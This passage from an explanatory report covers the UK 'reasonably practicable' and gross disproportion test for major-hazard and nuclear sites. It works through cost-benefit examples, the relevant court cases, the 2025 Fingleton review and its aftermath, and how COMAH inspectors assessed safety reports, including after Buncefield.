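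Neither example discounts future costs and benefits. HSE's guidance sets a discount rate of at least 3.5 per cent a year for costs, but no more than 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits. HSE's reason for the lower rate is that people value safety more as their living standards rise. At 1.5 per cent, the spending limit in the first example falls from £82,500 to about £68,000 if the operator pays for the measure at the start. If much of the cost comes later, discounting can make the measure easier to justify, because it reduces future costs faster than future benefits.

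An operator may have to adopt a measure on part of a site even if it is not reasonably practicable for the whole site. HSE expects operators to check whether the measure is reasonably practicable at locations where the risk is particularly high or the cost low. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of the Coal Board's roads.

Where several measures pass, the operator may not simply choose the cheapest. UKOPA gives an example, with fictional figures, of a pipeline through a suburb. Extra patrols would cost £2,700 a year and have a proportion factor of 4.1. Protective slabs over 100 metres of pipe would cost £3,125 a year and have a factor of 3.4. Both factors are well below 10, so both measures pass. The slabs would leave less risk than the patrols, so under HSE's principles the operator would have to lay them, and add the patrols if doing both was also reasonably practicable.

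### When the frequency is uncertain

The £200,000 measure failed because the operator estimated that the explosion would happen once in 100,000 years. A tenfold error in that estimate, which HSE treats as possible in circular 39, has a large effect on the example:

| Frequency of the explosion | Expected deaths prevented | Value at £1.65 million each | Spending limit at a factor of 10 | £200,000 measure |
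|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 0.0005 | £825 | £8,250 | Refused |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.005 | £8,250 | £82,500 | Refused |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.05 | £82,500 | £825,000 | Required |

The measure becomes required if the explosion is about 2.4 times as frequent as the operator thought, or roughly 1 in 41,000 a year. HSE says in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the operator has used the extreme value, HSE does not treat a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor as compelling evidence against the measure. If the operator's inputs are that uncertain, an inspector following the checklist would have good grounds to reject the operator's refusal.

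In one example, the pipeline association UKOPA calculates a factor of 24.9 for relaying 300 metres of rural pipeline in thicker pipe, and rejects the measure as grossly disproportionate. That conclusion would also be insecure if the inputs were uncertain by a factor of 3. Protective slabs on the same pipeline have a factor of 10.1, which UKOPA calls borderline. It tells the operator to check that all the assumptions are adequate and lean towards safety before rejecting the slabs.

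A tenfold underestimate of the frequency also uses up the entire margin that "gross" disproportion is meant to provide. A measure with a calculated factor of 10 then has a true factor of 1, so its cost only equals its benefit. HSE says that giving more weight to benefits at higher risk compensates "to some extent" for imprecision. Here the extra weight offsets the error but leaves none of the bias towards safety that the law requires.

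The estimate may also be too high, in which case the operator should spend even less. But the operator has to show gross disproportion, and cannot do so with a range of estimates if the cost is grossly disproportionate at one end and not at the other. HSE's Circular 39 calls for realistic costs and "cautious best estimates" of the risk, not worst-case assumptions throughout.

The operator of a familiar plant can often narrow the range with records of how often similar valves and pipes have failed. For a poorly understood hazard, there may be no such records. The operator may be unable to say whether a disaster will occur once in ten thousand years or once in a million, or whether it would kill 20 people or 200. Because these uncertainties multiply, if the frequency could be anywhere in the table and the deaths could be ten times higher, the spending limit could be anything from £8,250 to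 £8.25 million. The cost of almost any serious safety measure falls within that range, so the operator cannot use the calculation to decide whether to adopt it.

The inspector then applies the precautionary rule in circular 39 instead of the calculation, and asks whether the measure looks reasonable on its face. For the £200,000 measure, the inspector could ask whether it would work, how much of the hazard it would remove, and whether the price is ordinary for a plant of that kind. UKOPA includes a similar step from Irish guidance, under which the operator must turn to the precautionary principle if the benefit is too uncertain to tell whether a measure is reasonably practicable.

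### Where precaution stops

One objection to this rule is that it has no clear stopping point. Engineers can usually think of another sensible barrier, and installing it leaves the frequency of the accident as uncertain as before, so the same argument supports the next one. The law limits what operators must do for this reason. UKOPA points out that a firm could spend boundless time and money trying to reduce a risk to zero, and that economic activity would cease if nothing limited the duty. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* adds that society has limited resources and competing demands on them. Money spent on preventing a very unlikely explosion is not available for preventing common accidents.

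The guidance contains several replies. One is that the precautionary principle applies only when there is a reason to invoke it. Circular 39 and a separate UK government note set much the same two conditions for doing so. These conditions exclude purely imaginary dangers, but they determine only when precaution should start, not when an operator with a real hazard can stop adding measures.

The checklist's remark about extreme values suggests a better reply. An operator that does not know the frequency may still be able to estimate the highest credible value and use it to set a spending limit, although a high one. If the explosion could not be more frequent than 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator in the example can refuse any measure that costs more than £825,000, even if it looks reasonable to an engineer.

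The ceiling also falls once the operator can show that earlier measures work, because HSE compares each new measure with the present situation. If the first barrier removes 90 per cent of the risk, a second that removed the rest would prevent only 0.005 deaths even at the highest credible frequency, so its ceiling would be £82,500.

Where these replies are unavailable, the only stopping point left is the one in circular 39, which is reached when neither side can identify any further measure that looks reasonable. HSE requires face-to-face discussions about this whenever the societal risk is appreciable. The objection is therefore strongest for a hazard whose frequency nobody can put an upper limit on and whose barriers nobody can test, because the stopping point then depends on the judgement of the people in those discussions.

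### What a calculation can establish

If the proportion factor is 1 or less, circular 39 says that the operator must implement the measure, even when the risk is nearly broadly acceptable. A high factor does not by itself excuse the operator from the measure. According to the checklist, a cost-benefit analysis alone cannot show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and it cannot justify intolerable risks or evidently poor engineering. An operator also cannot use one to argue for less than relevant good practice.

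ONR takes the same view for nuclear sites. It treats the test of gross disproportion as primarily qualitative and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases. The operator's case should rest mainly on a reasoned argument, supported by figures where they help.

Firms also differ in how they apply the test, even in rail, an industry with long experience of safety analysis. In a 2025 review, the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), found "a lack of consistency in how reasonable practicability is tested". A year later, it reported that the industry had responded with new training and an updated tool for cost-benefit analysis.

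Numbers can be useful even when they are too uncertain to decide the question. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting (UKOPA, 2006) advise that novel situations usually need quantification, and that cost-benefit analysis should not undermine good engineering practice. These two pieces of advice are compatible if the operator uses the calculation to find out which assumptions matter. In the worked example, the operator learns that its refusal depends on the chance of the explosion being below about 1 in 41,000 a year. It can then look for evidence of this, which an inspector can ask to see.

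## What the courts have held, and the proposal to change the test

If an operator and an inspector disagree about whether a measure is reasonably practicable, a court or tribunal decides. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, judges have said more about what counts as a risk, who has to prove what, and how far a firm may rely on an official standard. One Supreme Court justice has questioned whether the disproportion has to be gross, and in November 2025 a government-commissioned review proposed dropping that requirement.

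### Baker v Quantum Clothing

Stephanie Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989, and the noise there damaged her hearing, according to Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*. She and other knitting workers sued their employers over average daily exposure of 85 to 90 decibels, and the dispute ended with the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). The decibel scale is logarithmic, so noise at 90 decibels carries about three times as much sound energy as noise at 85.

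The Department of Employment had published a code of practice in 1972 that set a limit of 90 decibels for daily exposure. The workers argued that keeping within the limit was not enough, because years of exposure to lower levels could damage hearing. They said employers should have realised this well before the Noise at Work Regulations 1989 came into force in January 1990. They relied on the law of negligence and on section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

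The trial judge rejected the claims against employers with average knowledge of the risk. The Court of Appeal thought those employers should have acted earlier, but the Supreme Court restored the judge's decision by three votes (Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville) to two (Lords Kerr and Clarke). According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), the average employer was not liable for exposure at these levels before 1990, and section 29 was no stricter than the common law of negligence.

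The Court of Appeal had held in *Larner v British Steel* (1993) that a workplace could be unsafe under section 29 even if nobody could have foreseen the danger. The Supreme Court overruled that decision, as *Loud & clear?* (O'Leary, 2011) notes, and tied safety to what a reasonable employer could have foreseen at the time. A critic quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* called this absurd, because a worker injured by noise was obviously not safe. On the critic's reading, the injury would establish that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Under the majority's reading, the employer does not have to show this if it could not have foreseen the danger.

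Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, also criticised the test from *Edwards*. He called "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which in his view only required the employer to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) quotes the remark and reports disagreement about whether it is binding. It probably isn't, because the majority had already found that the average employer had broken no duty and so did not need to decide how large a disproportion the law requires. HSE and ONR have continued to use the stricter test. But the remark comes from the country's highest court, and an operator resisting an expensive measure would cite it.

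### Relying on an official standard

*Baker* gives considerable protection to a firm that follows its industry's standard, but the protection depends on what the firm knows. The courts apply a rule from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a claim by the widow of a tool-setter who had died of cancer after exposure to mineral oil at work. An employer may follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. The employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge, and if it knows more than others about a risk, it may have to take more than the usual precautions.

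Two of the larger employers in *Baker*, Meridian and Pretty Polly, fell under that last part of the rule. The trial judge found that they understood the risk better than the average employer and should have acted from 1985. The Supreme Court left that finding in place, so for about five years these two firms had to do more than follow the official code. The case shows that a firm whose own staff have discovered a danger cannot rely on a standard that takes no account of it. It doesn't show how much a court would make a firm spend, because the additional measure was mainly hearing protection, which is cheap.

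A code's legal effect also depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. In a prosecution, a firm that has followed an Approved Code of Practice has done enough on the matters the code covers, but it may still be liable in a civil claim. Bampton (2025), in *Civil Liability and Legionella*, tells people who manage water systems that compliance with L8, the code on legionella bacteria, is no defence to a civil claim. This is advice from the chief executive of a professional body, so it carries less weight than a court judgment.

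*Baker* applies only partly to major hazards. The workers were claiming compensation for past injuries, whereas regulators enforce the general duties of the 1974 Act through notices and prosecutions. Section 47 prevents anyone from suing for a breach of those duties. The 1972 code also covered the specific hazard that injured the workers and set a numerical limit for it. HSE asks for more than good practice mainly where no standard covers the hazard so directly. For example, the operator of the gas depot beside the housing estate could not claim to have relied on official advice about the neighbours.

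The harm also differs in scale and timing. Hearing loss develops over years, so a firm can measure the noise, learn from the injuries and change its practices. An operator cannot do this with an explosion, so it has to make its case beforehand. COMAH operators at the larger sites must do so in writing, which makes it hard for them to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

Lord Mance's remark would transfer to the 1974 Act more easily than the rest of the judgment because it concerns words that the 1961 Act also uses. Cetnik and Keen (2011) anticipated in *Back to the future?* that *Baker* might affect how courts interpret other statutes.

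### Risk as the possibility of danger

Prosecutors can act before anyone is hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's cooling system had contained legionella bacteria, which can cause a fatal pneumonia. The trustees appealed against their conviction under section 3 of the 1974 Act, arguing that the prosecution had to prove actual danger to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed because "risk" conveys the possibility of danger. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the judges thought a narrower meaning would result in "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

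Read literally, that could cover almost anything, since nearly every activity carries some possibility of danger. Later courts narrowed it by excluding trivial or fanciful risks. In *Regina v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction under section 3 after a small boy jumped from some steps in a school playground and later died. The judges noted that the playground had many other places a child might jump from, none of which had caused an accident or worried any parent, teacher or governor.

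An operator with a clean record could use the same argument, but only if the record is long enough to be evidence of safety. A plant that has an accident on average once in a thousand years has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without one, so a clean ten-year record is very weak evidence that a plant is safe.

The Court of Appeal considered foreseeability in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), heard together with an appeal by the waste company Veolia. A Tangerine employee had died after becoming trapped in a jelly-bean machine. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judges had to consider whether the reasoning in *Baker* applied to the 1974 Act, because the Supreme Court had decided that case while the appeals were pending. They accepted that foreseeability matters, because whether a risk exists depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen a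 danger. But the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident. Both companies lost their appeals, and New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) summarised the lesson as a duty to look beyond the obvious risks.

This suits major hazards, since disasters often follow a sequence of failures that nobody had imagined. A refinery operator that knew escaping fuel could ignite cannot argue that it never thought of the exact combination of valve, alarm and weather that caused a fire. The duty still does not cover a kind of danger that nobody could have anticipated.

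### Who has to prove what

In most criminal trials, the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence. Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes an exception when the duty is to do something so far as is reasonably practicable. The accused then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. That standard is lower than the one the prosecution must meet.

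The House of Lords set out who must prove what in *R v Chargot* (2008), after the death of a dumper truck driver. Nobody had seen the accident, and how it happened remained unknown. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) reports the judges' view that the prosecution must prove that the employer did not achieve the result described in section 2 or 3, which in practice means proving that people were exposed to a material risk. The prosecution does not have to identify the precaution that would have saved the driver. Once the prosecution has proved the exposure, the employer must show that it took all reasonably practicable steps.

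The burden of proof matters most where nobody can estimate the risk with confidence. Under section 40, the operator has to persuade the court that the cost of a safeguard was out of proportion to the risk, so uncertainty counts against an operator that refused one. It would help the operator if the prosecution had to prove that the safeguard was reasonably practicable. HSE's presumption in favour of taking a measure therefore has a firm legal basis, whatever the courts eventually decide about the word "gross".

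None of these criminal appeals tested HSE's view that a major-hazard operator may have to go beyond good practice. They decided what counts as a risk and which side must prove what. *Baker* comes closest to an example of a court requiring more than a published standard, and the two larger employers in that case lost because of what they knew about noise. The number of people at risk and the novelty of the hazard did not affect that outcome.

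### The argument for a test of proportionality

Fingleton, an economist, led a taskforce that the Prime Minister set up in 2025 to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. The taskforce made 47 recommendations that November. Fingleton argues that nuclear regulators and operators have concentrated on the words "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". An operator that disagrees with an inspector usually finds it cheaper to add the safeguard than to argue, and few operators face enough competition to care about the cost. Inspectors may then treat the safeguard as good practice for the next plant, which raises standards even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

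Fingleton's clearest example is ONR's objective for radiation doses to the public. HSE regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. Under the standard model of radiation harm, the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5 per cent for each sievert. A one-in-a-million annual risk therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR uses as its objective for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR says that its inspectors need not pursue improvements below the objective, but Fingleton replies that both operators and inspectors treat it as a target to meet.

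Fingleton also argues that excessive caution harms people. One reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas damages people's health. An inspector deciding whether to require another safeguard may not count the effects of the resulting delay on people elsewhere. Fingleton accepts that weighing these effects is a matter for ministers, and wants them to do so when they decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

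Fingleton considers the case law inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark and an earlier judgment that asked only whether precautions were "disproportionate". In Recommendation 8, he proposes secondary legislation under section 50 of the 1974 Act to change the test from whether a measure is grossly disproportionate to whether it is proportionate. A court would consider six matters: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any relevant official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

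Parts of Fingleton's proposal would strengthen the case for doing more about major hazards. HSE has long believed that the number of people at risk should affect how much an operator must do, but concedes that the courts have never confirmed this. The proposed legislation would. The last of the six matters, the loss of a desirable activity, would help operators instead. HSE does not allow a firm to argue that a safeguard would make its project unviable, but a court that had to consider that loss might well listen to the argument.

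The change would most affect measures that cost several times the value of the harm they prevent. In the earlier example of an explosion that would kill 20 people, preventing the deaths was worth £8,250, and an operator using a factor of 10 had to spend up to £82,500. Fingleton doesn't propose a number to replace the 10. If courts took "proportionate" to mean that costs should roughly match benefits, the operator could refuse a £50,000 measure that it has to take today.

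The new wording would help much less with a poorly understood hazard. The spending limit in that example could be anything from £8,250 to £8.25 million when both the frequency of the explosion and the number of deaths were uncertain. Replacing the factor of 10 with a factor of 1 would lower that range to between £825 and £825,000. An operator still couldn't tell from the calculation whether to install most safeguards, and it would still have to prove its case because section 40 would still apply.

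### How good the evidence is

Fingleton does not give references for his case studies, because he wanted people to speak openly and had to protect their privacy. As a result, other engineers cannot check what the inspectors knew or why they objected. The details he does publish suggest that the word "gross" caused few of the problems.

The best documented case concerns the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for such reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. An inspector suggested alternatives, including a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. Fingleton calls the alternatives grossly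 disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. If they were grossly disproportionate, Hitachi-GE was already entitled to refuse them, and a weaker test would have made no difference. The inspectors' mistake was to treat Sizewell B's practice as relevant to a reactor it did not fit.

Expensive air filters added to the same reactor design reduced doses by only a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. For a member of the public, whose limit is 1 millisievert a year, the standard model implies that this lowers the chance of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, that is worth roughly a penny a year for each person exposed. The filters look like a poor use of money under any test, but Fingleton gives neither their price nor the number of people exposed, so readers cannot calculate how disproportionate the cost was.

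Other examples show how much operators could achieve under the existing law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. Another operator rejected modular construction because it assumed the regulator would object, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked it about the idea. Fingleton also found that operators rarely compared costs and benefits numerically, which suggests that many give up on the argument before the size of the disproportion matters.

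His most quotable figures are the £700 million that Hinkley Point C spent on protecting fish and the £100 million that the HS2 railway spent on a tunnel for bats. Both projects spent the money because of planning and habitats law, not the 1974 Act, so Recommendation 8 would not have saved any of it.

Fingleton also overstates how unusual Britain is when he writes that gross disproportion "is not used internationally". The Republic of Ireland's energy regulator expects operators to apply it, and Australia's model workplace safety law includes "grossly disproportionate" in its definition of what is reasonably practicable.

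A better argument for legislation is that the present test is vague. A company that could face prosecution, and would have to prove its own defence, has good reason to do more than the law requires if it can't tell exactly what the law requires. A definition might reduce that caution even if it left the requirement unchanged. The test is also easy to get wrong. The UK government's response to the review says employers must act provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, when the test is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

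### The law in December 2026

The Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. In their detailed response in March 2026, however, ministers promised to define gross disproportion in legislation rather than abolish it. The definition was meant to help employers in the nuclear industry work out what the term means in practice. Ministers planned to consult by the summer and finalise any changes before the end of the year, and said that any option they chose had to maintain the protection of workers and the public.

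| | Present law | Fingleton's proposal | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an operator may refuse a measure | If the cost is grossly disproportionate | If the measure is not proportionate, considering six matters | If the cost is grossly disproportionate, as legislation will define it |
| Who the test applies to | Everyone with a "reasonably practicable" duty | Potentially everyone under the 1974 Act, though the review is about nuclear sites | Employers in the nuclear industry |
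| Position in December 2026 | In force | Not adopted in this form | Apparently no legislation yet |

The timetable has slipped. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. Neither the consultation on gross disproportion nor any regulations defining it appear to have been published. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the government's target for completing the whole overhaul.

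The regulators have moved faster because they can change guidance without Parliament. In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers which changes they had made or intended to make, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has also published a policy on how its inspectors should use relevant good practice, which restates its view that the law does not prescribe such practice. Over the summer it consulted on its Safety Assessment Principles, the main criteria by which inspectors judge nuclear safety cases. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

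These changes may make inspectors less likely to insist on a particular standard, but they do not alter the legal duty. The nine principles the government issued for the nuclear industry in February do not alter it either. They are partly meant to stop operators from applying nuclear procedures to ordinary hazards such as scaffolding.

The government has not proposed to change the test outside the nuclear industry. In March it said it was reviewing only how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability of risk framework, not the framework itself. If ministers legislate for nuclear employers alone, a statutory definition of "reasonably practicable" will apply to nuclear power stations, while chemical works covered by the same Act will still have to follow the judgment in *Edwards*.

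## How inspectors have applied the guidance at major-hazard sites

Operators and inspectors usually argue about what is reasonably practicable long before a court could hear the case. At chemical plants and fuel depots, much of the argument takes place while inspectors assess the site's safety report. HSE and the environmental agencies regulate these sites jointly as the COMAH Competent Authority, whose instructions describe what inspectors should ask for. Evidence of what inspectors have asked for in practice comes from an early account by an HSE official, consultants who help operators write safety reports, and the regulators' response to the Buncefield explosion of 2005.

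### How a team assesses a safety report

Britton (2003) reported in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* that over 350 sites, known as top-tier sites, had to submit a safety report. More than 100 of them had come under the rules for the first time, including whisky warehouses, explosives sites and steelworks. The operator of a new site must wait for the Competent Authority's conclusions before starting work there, and every operator must review its report at least every five years.

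A team of specialists reads the safety report, and each returns a form to an assessment manager. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* lists separate criteria for accident prediction, mechanical engineering, control systems, human factors, emergency response and several other subjects. HSE updated its assessment manual for the 2015 version of COMAH but says assessors still look for the same things in a safety report.

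One part of HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide*, written under the earlier regulations, describes how an assessor checks operators' predictions for sites that store highly flammable liquids. The assessor first skims the report for the worst possible accident and the number of people it could kill or injure, because this determines how much proof the operator must provide. References to recognised codes may be enough if few people are at risk, but the assessor may expect figures if an accident could kill many neighbours.

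The assessor then compares the report with each criterion and records any deficiency. In HSE's sample entry, a report leaves out the catastrophic failure of a storage vessel, so it fails the criterion on identifying major accidents and the operator has to provide more information.

HSE also warns assessors about weak arguments. An operator can't dismiss a severe accident that involves a failed component, a mistaken response and a safeguard that is out of action by asserting that its probability is below one in a million. Its case also can't depend on heroism, such as a worker returning to the control room while suffering from the effects of toxic gas. If the risk is low enough only if people almost never make mistakes, the operator may need automatic protection.

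Even where an operator has complied with a standard, assessors look for risks that remain. HSE expects the operator to list possible practical improvements and justify not making them, but it does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis in the safety report.

The whole team decides whether the operator has done enough. Under circular 37, the withdrawn guidance on COMAH sites, HSE told the team to consider the level of risk, the operator's arguments and any measures the operator had not considered. Managers settled disagreements. HSE gave assessors a database of the costs of risk-reduction measures, in addition to its database of the measures themselves, so a team proposing a measure had some idea of its price.

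In circular 39, the withdrawn guidance on safety cases, HSE told inspectors to discuss with the operator any measure the team found that looked reasonable and to agree a way forward, taking a "firm but fair" line. The operator did not automatically have to install the measure and could argue that it was grossly disproportionate, especially if it had to be retrofitted to an old plant. HSE expected inspectors to reach the vast majority of these decisions relatively quickly.

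Measures that take time to install go into an improvement plan with dates. According to Britton, the safety report is then a major part of the inspection programme, and inspectors check on site that the operator does what the report describes.

### What assessors found in the reports

Britton worked in HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate and wrote just after the first round of COMAH safety reports. Assessors had initially returned up to 30 per cent of them for further work. He says the operators had not made the case that their sites were safe or shown that they could do no more to prevent a major accident, though this did not mean the sites were unsafe.

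The most common faults were basic. Many operators described their safety measures and asserted that these were sufficient without linking them to particular accidents, although the first criterion in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* requires them to. Others cited company standards without explaining what these covered or why they were relevant. In these cases, assessors could not tell whether the site met good practice, so they had little basis for discussing measures beyond it.

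Operators were also reluctant to say how many people each accident might kill or injure, because the safety report would go on a public register. HSE insisted on the numbers. Without them, neither side could compare the cost of a further measure with the harm it would prevent.

Britton also told operators who followed recognised standards throughout to consider whether the site's location, or serious consequences on the site itself, meant that they should take additional measures. This goes a little further than the example in HSE's 2003 guidance, because it applies even when the standard fully covers the case. But he only advises operators to consider such measures, and he does not say how often assessors made an operator add them.

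Fifteen years later, consultants were still reporting some of the same faults. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, compare some safety reports to a pile of bricks that the operator has thrown into a river and calls a bridge, with all the material there but no explanation of why it will hold. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019), in *Joining up the dots*, say that assessors increasingly ask for the "story" of how each accident would develop, and request supporting documents to check an operator's claims. The paper recommends comparing the controls for each accident with good practice, then looking for additional measures and including both results in the improvement plan. Consultants tend to meet operators who need help, so their experience may make safety reports in general look worse than they are.

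### Requests for particular measures

Published accounts of the arguments for and against a specific measure are much harder to find than general advice. Three published cases had quite different outcomes.

Britton's example is the improvement plan of a steelworks that handled carbide, which gives off an explosive gas when wet. While preparing its safety report, the operator found four shortcomings. It decided to seal the floor drains and to rebuild the ground around the unloading bay and storage silo so that water would run off. It was still studying whether lorries could unload indoors and whether workers could clear snow and ice from railway wagons before they entered the hall. The operator had asked "What more can I do?" and found cheap, sensible measures before an inspector had to suggest them. Britton does not say whether any published standard already called for these measures, so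 they may have gone beyond good practice or only brought the site up to it.

In an anonymised case from Rushton and Finch, the operator persuaded the regulator that it had already done enough. A chemical reactor had monitors for oxygen and for fuel. The regulator inferred from the documents that the operator prevented explosions by keeping the fuel too concentrated to burn, and asked why it did not treat the fuel monitors as safety equipment. The operator explained that it instead kept the oxygen too low for an explosion, so the oxygen monitors counted as safety equipment and the fuel monitors served only to run the process. The operator might have avoided the dispute by explaining this clearly in its safety report.

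Rushton and Finch add that it is not generally the regulator's role to choose an operator's technology. An operator may pick a process that is not the safest available, but may then have to add other measures to make up for it.

The third case is older and much larger. In the 1970s, HSE studied the combined risk to the public from several companies' installations at Canvey Island and a proposed refinery. According to HSE's assessment guide, the first study, published in 1978, found the risk unacceptable. The companies accepted that they had to reduce it, although nobody had yet agreed on numerical criteria for such sites. A second study, published in 1981, accounted for the proposed improvements, used better risk assessment methods, and estimated that the risk was about 20 times lower. The most exposed residents still faced about a 1 in 29,000 chance of death each year.

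HSE then decided no further reduction in risk was necessary at Canvey, and critics accused it of accepting too much risk. HSE conceded that others could legitimately disagree. It said it decided each case on the facts of risk, consequences and costs, and that nobody should automatically apply its judgement about Canvey elsewhere. The remaining risk was 35 times the level that HSE now calls broadly acceptable. Under circular 37, an operator with that level of risk would have had to make a site-specific case for not reducing it further.

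At Canvey, HSE asked for more than good practice because of the total risk to the neighbourhood, which no standard for a single plant would have covered. It was also prepared to stop asking while the risk was still well above the level people regard as trivial.

### The response to Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London overflowed for about forty minutes during a pipeline delivery. The vapour ignited, and the explosion severely damaged nearby offices and set fire to many other tanks, according to EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report*.

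The three companies operating at Buncefield each had a top-tier site, so each already had to submit a safety report. After the explosion, HSE told assessors, in a note added to its assessment guide, to consult a specialist team about petrol while HSE worked out a new approach.

The regulators changed the standard for the whole sector through a series of steps over several years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
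| October 2006 | A task group of regulators and industry publishes its first recommendations |
| March 2007 | The official investigation board recommends independent, automatic overfill protection |
| June 2007 | Deadline for sites to assess how reliable their overfill protection needs to be |
| November 2007 | Deadline for sites to improve how they manage maintenance, testing and operations |
| February 2008 | The Competent Authority publishes its containment policy |
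| May 2008 | The Competent Authority drafts a standard for overfill protection |
| 2009 | The task group's successor publishes minimum standards for petrol storage |
| December 2011 | Proposed deadline for existing sites to meet the draft overfill standard |

Overfill protection was the clearest addition to earlier practice. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), systems at fuel depots before the accident typically ranged from fully automated to simple manual. With a manual system, a worker had to notice that a tank was too full and stop the flow. The draft standard called for a system that would stop the flow automatically and have no physical or electrical connection to the gauge that normally measures the level, so that it would still work if the gauge stuck.

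The system also had to reach at least level 1, the lowest of four "safety integrity levels", which measure how reliably safety equipment works. Level 1 allows the equipment to fail up to one in ten times it is needed. For a depot with a manual system, having to install separate, automatic equipment was a bigger change than meeting this modest reliability requirement.

At first, the regulators let each site work out how reliable its protection needed to be. Operators used a method called layers of protection analysis, which multiplies how often something goes wrong by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. When the regulators reviewed a sample of these studies, they found fundamental errors. Some operators were too optimistic about human error or counted the same worker's checks more than once. Others ignored the number of tanks on the site, or the possibility of one fault disabling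 several pieces of equipment.

A hypothetical depot shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that a tank's gauge sticks once in ten years, that a control-room worker misses one rising tank in ten, and that a separate switch fails one time in ten. Multiplying these together gives one overflow in 1,000 years. But if the worker relies on the same stuck gauge, they will probably notice nothing, and the true figure is closer to one in 100 years. At a site with ten such tanks, one would overflow about every ten years. The operator's study could use a reasonable figure for each failure and still understate the site's risk by a factor of 100 if it treated the worker's check as independent of the gauge and counted only one tank.

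The Competent Authority said studies with such errors might not show that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. A common minimum standard deals with part of this problem, because an operator must install the automatic system even if it calculates that it doesn't need one.

The regulators' approach to containment was less of a departure. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Policy on Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments* (2008) covers bunds, the walled enclosures that catch liquid escaping from a tank. A bund should be impermeable and normally hold at least 110 per cent of the largest tank's capacity or 25 per cent of the total capacity of the tanks inside it, whichever is greater. For flammable liquids, the bund's joints and the places where pipes pass through its walls must resist fire. The operator must also plan for spilled fuel and firefighting water that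 escape from the bund.

The Competent Authority said these measures largely confirmed current good practice, but it also told existing sites to upgrade to "the new standards". Both descriptions can be right. Many depots were more than 40 years old, and a bund that met 1960s practice could fall well short of 2008 practice, so asking a depot to rebuild its bund brought it up to current good practice. The authority also raised the standard of good practice when it asked depots to replace manual overfill systems with automatic ones.

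### How far old depots had to change

The containment policy applied immediately to new sites, and to existing sites that planned significant changes. Other existing sites had to upgrade as far as was reasonably practicable, starting with the highest-risk sites. Each operator had to compare its site with the policy and draw up a plan with completion dates that the Competent Authority would accept. The regulators acknowledged that the work could be expensive and might in some cases take 10 to 20 years. A depot with an inadequate bund could therefore keep operating for years after the regulators had identified the problem, as long as it followed an agreed plan.

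The proposed timetable for overfill protection was much shorter. In the draft standard, the COMAH Competent Authority expected existing sites to finish by the end of 2011, six years after the explosion. It made an exception for sites where the automatic system could create a worse danger. Closing a valve quickly against moving fuel sends a surge of pressure back along the pipe, which might burst. Those sites could wait until engineers had found a practical solution and would then have three years to install it. In the meantime, inspectors would visit depots to check that operators were maintaining their existing systems properly.

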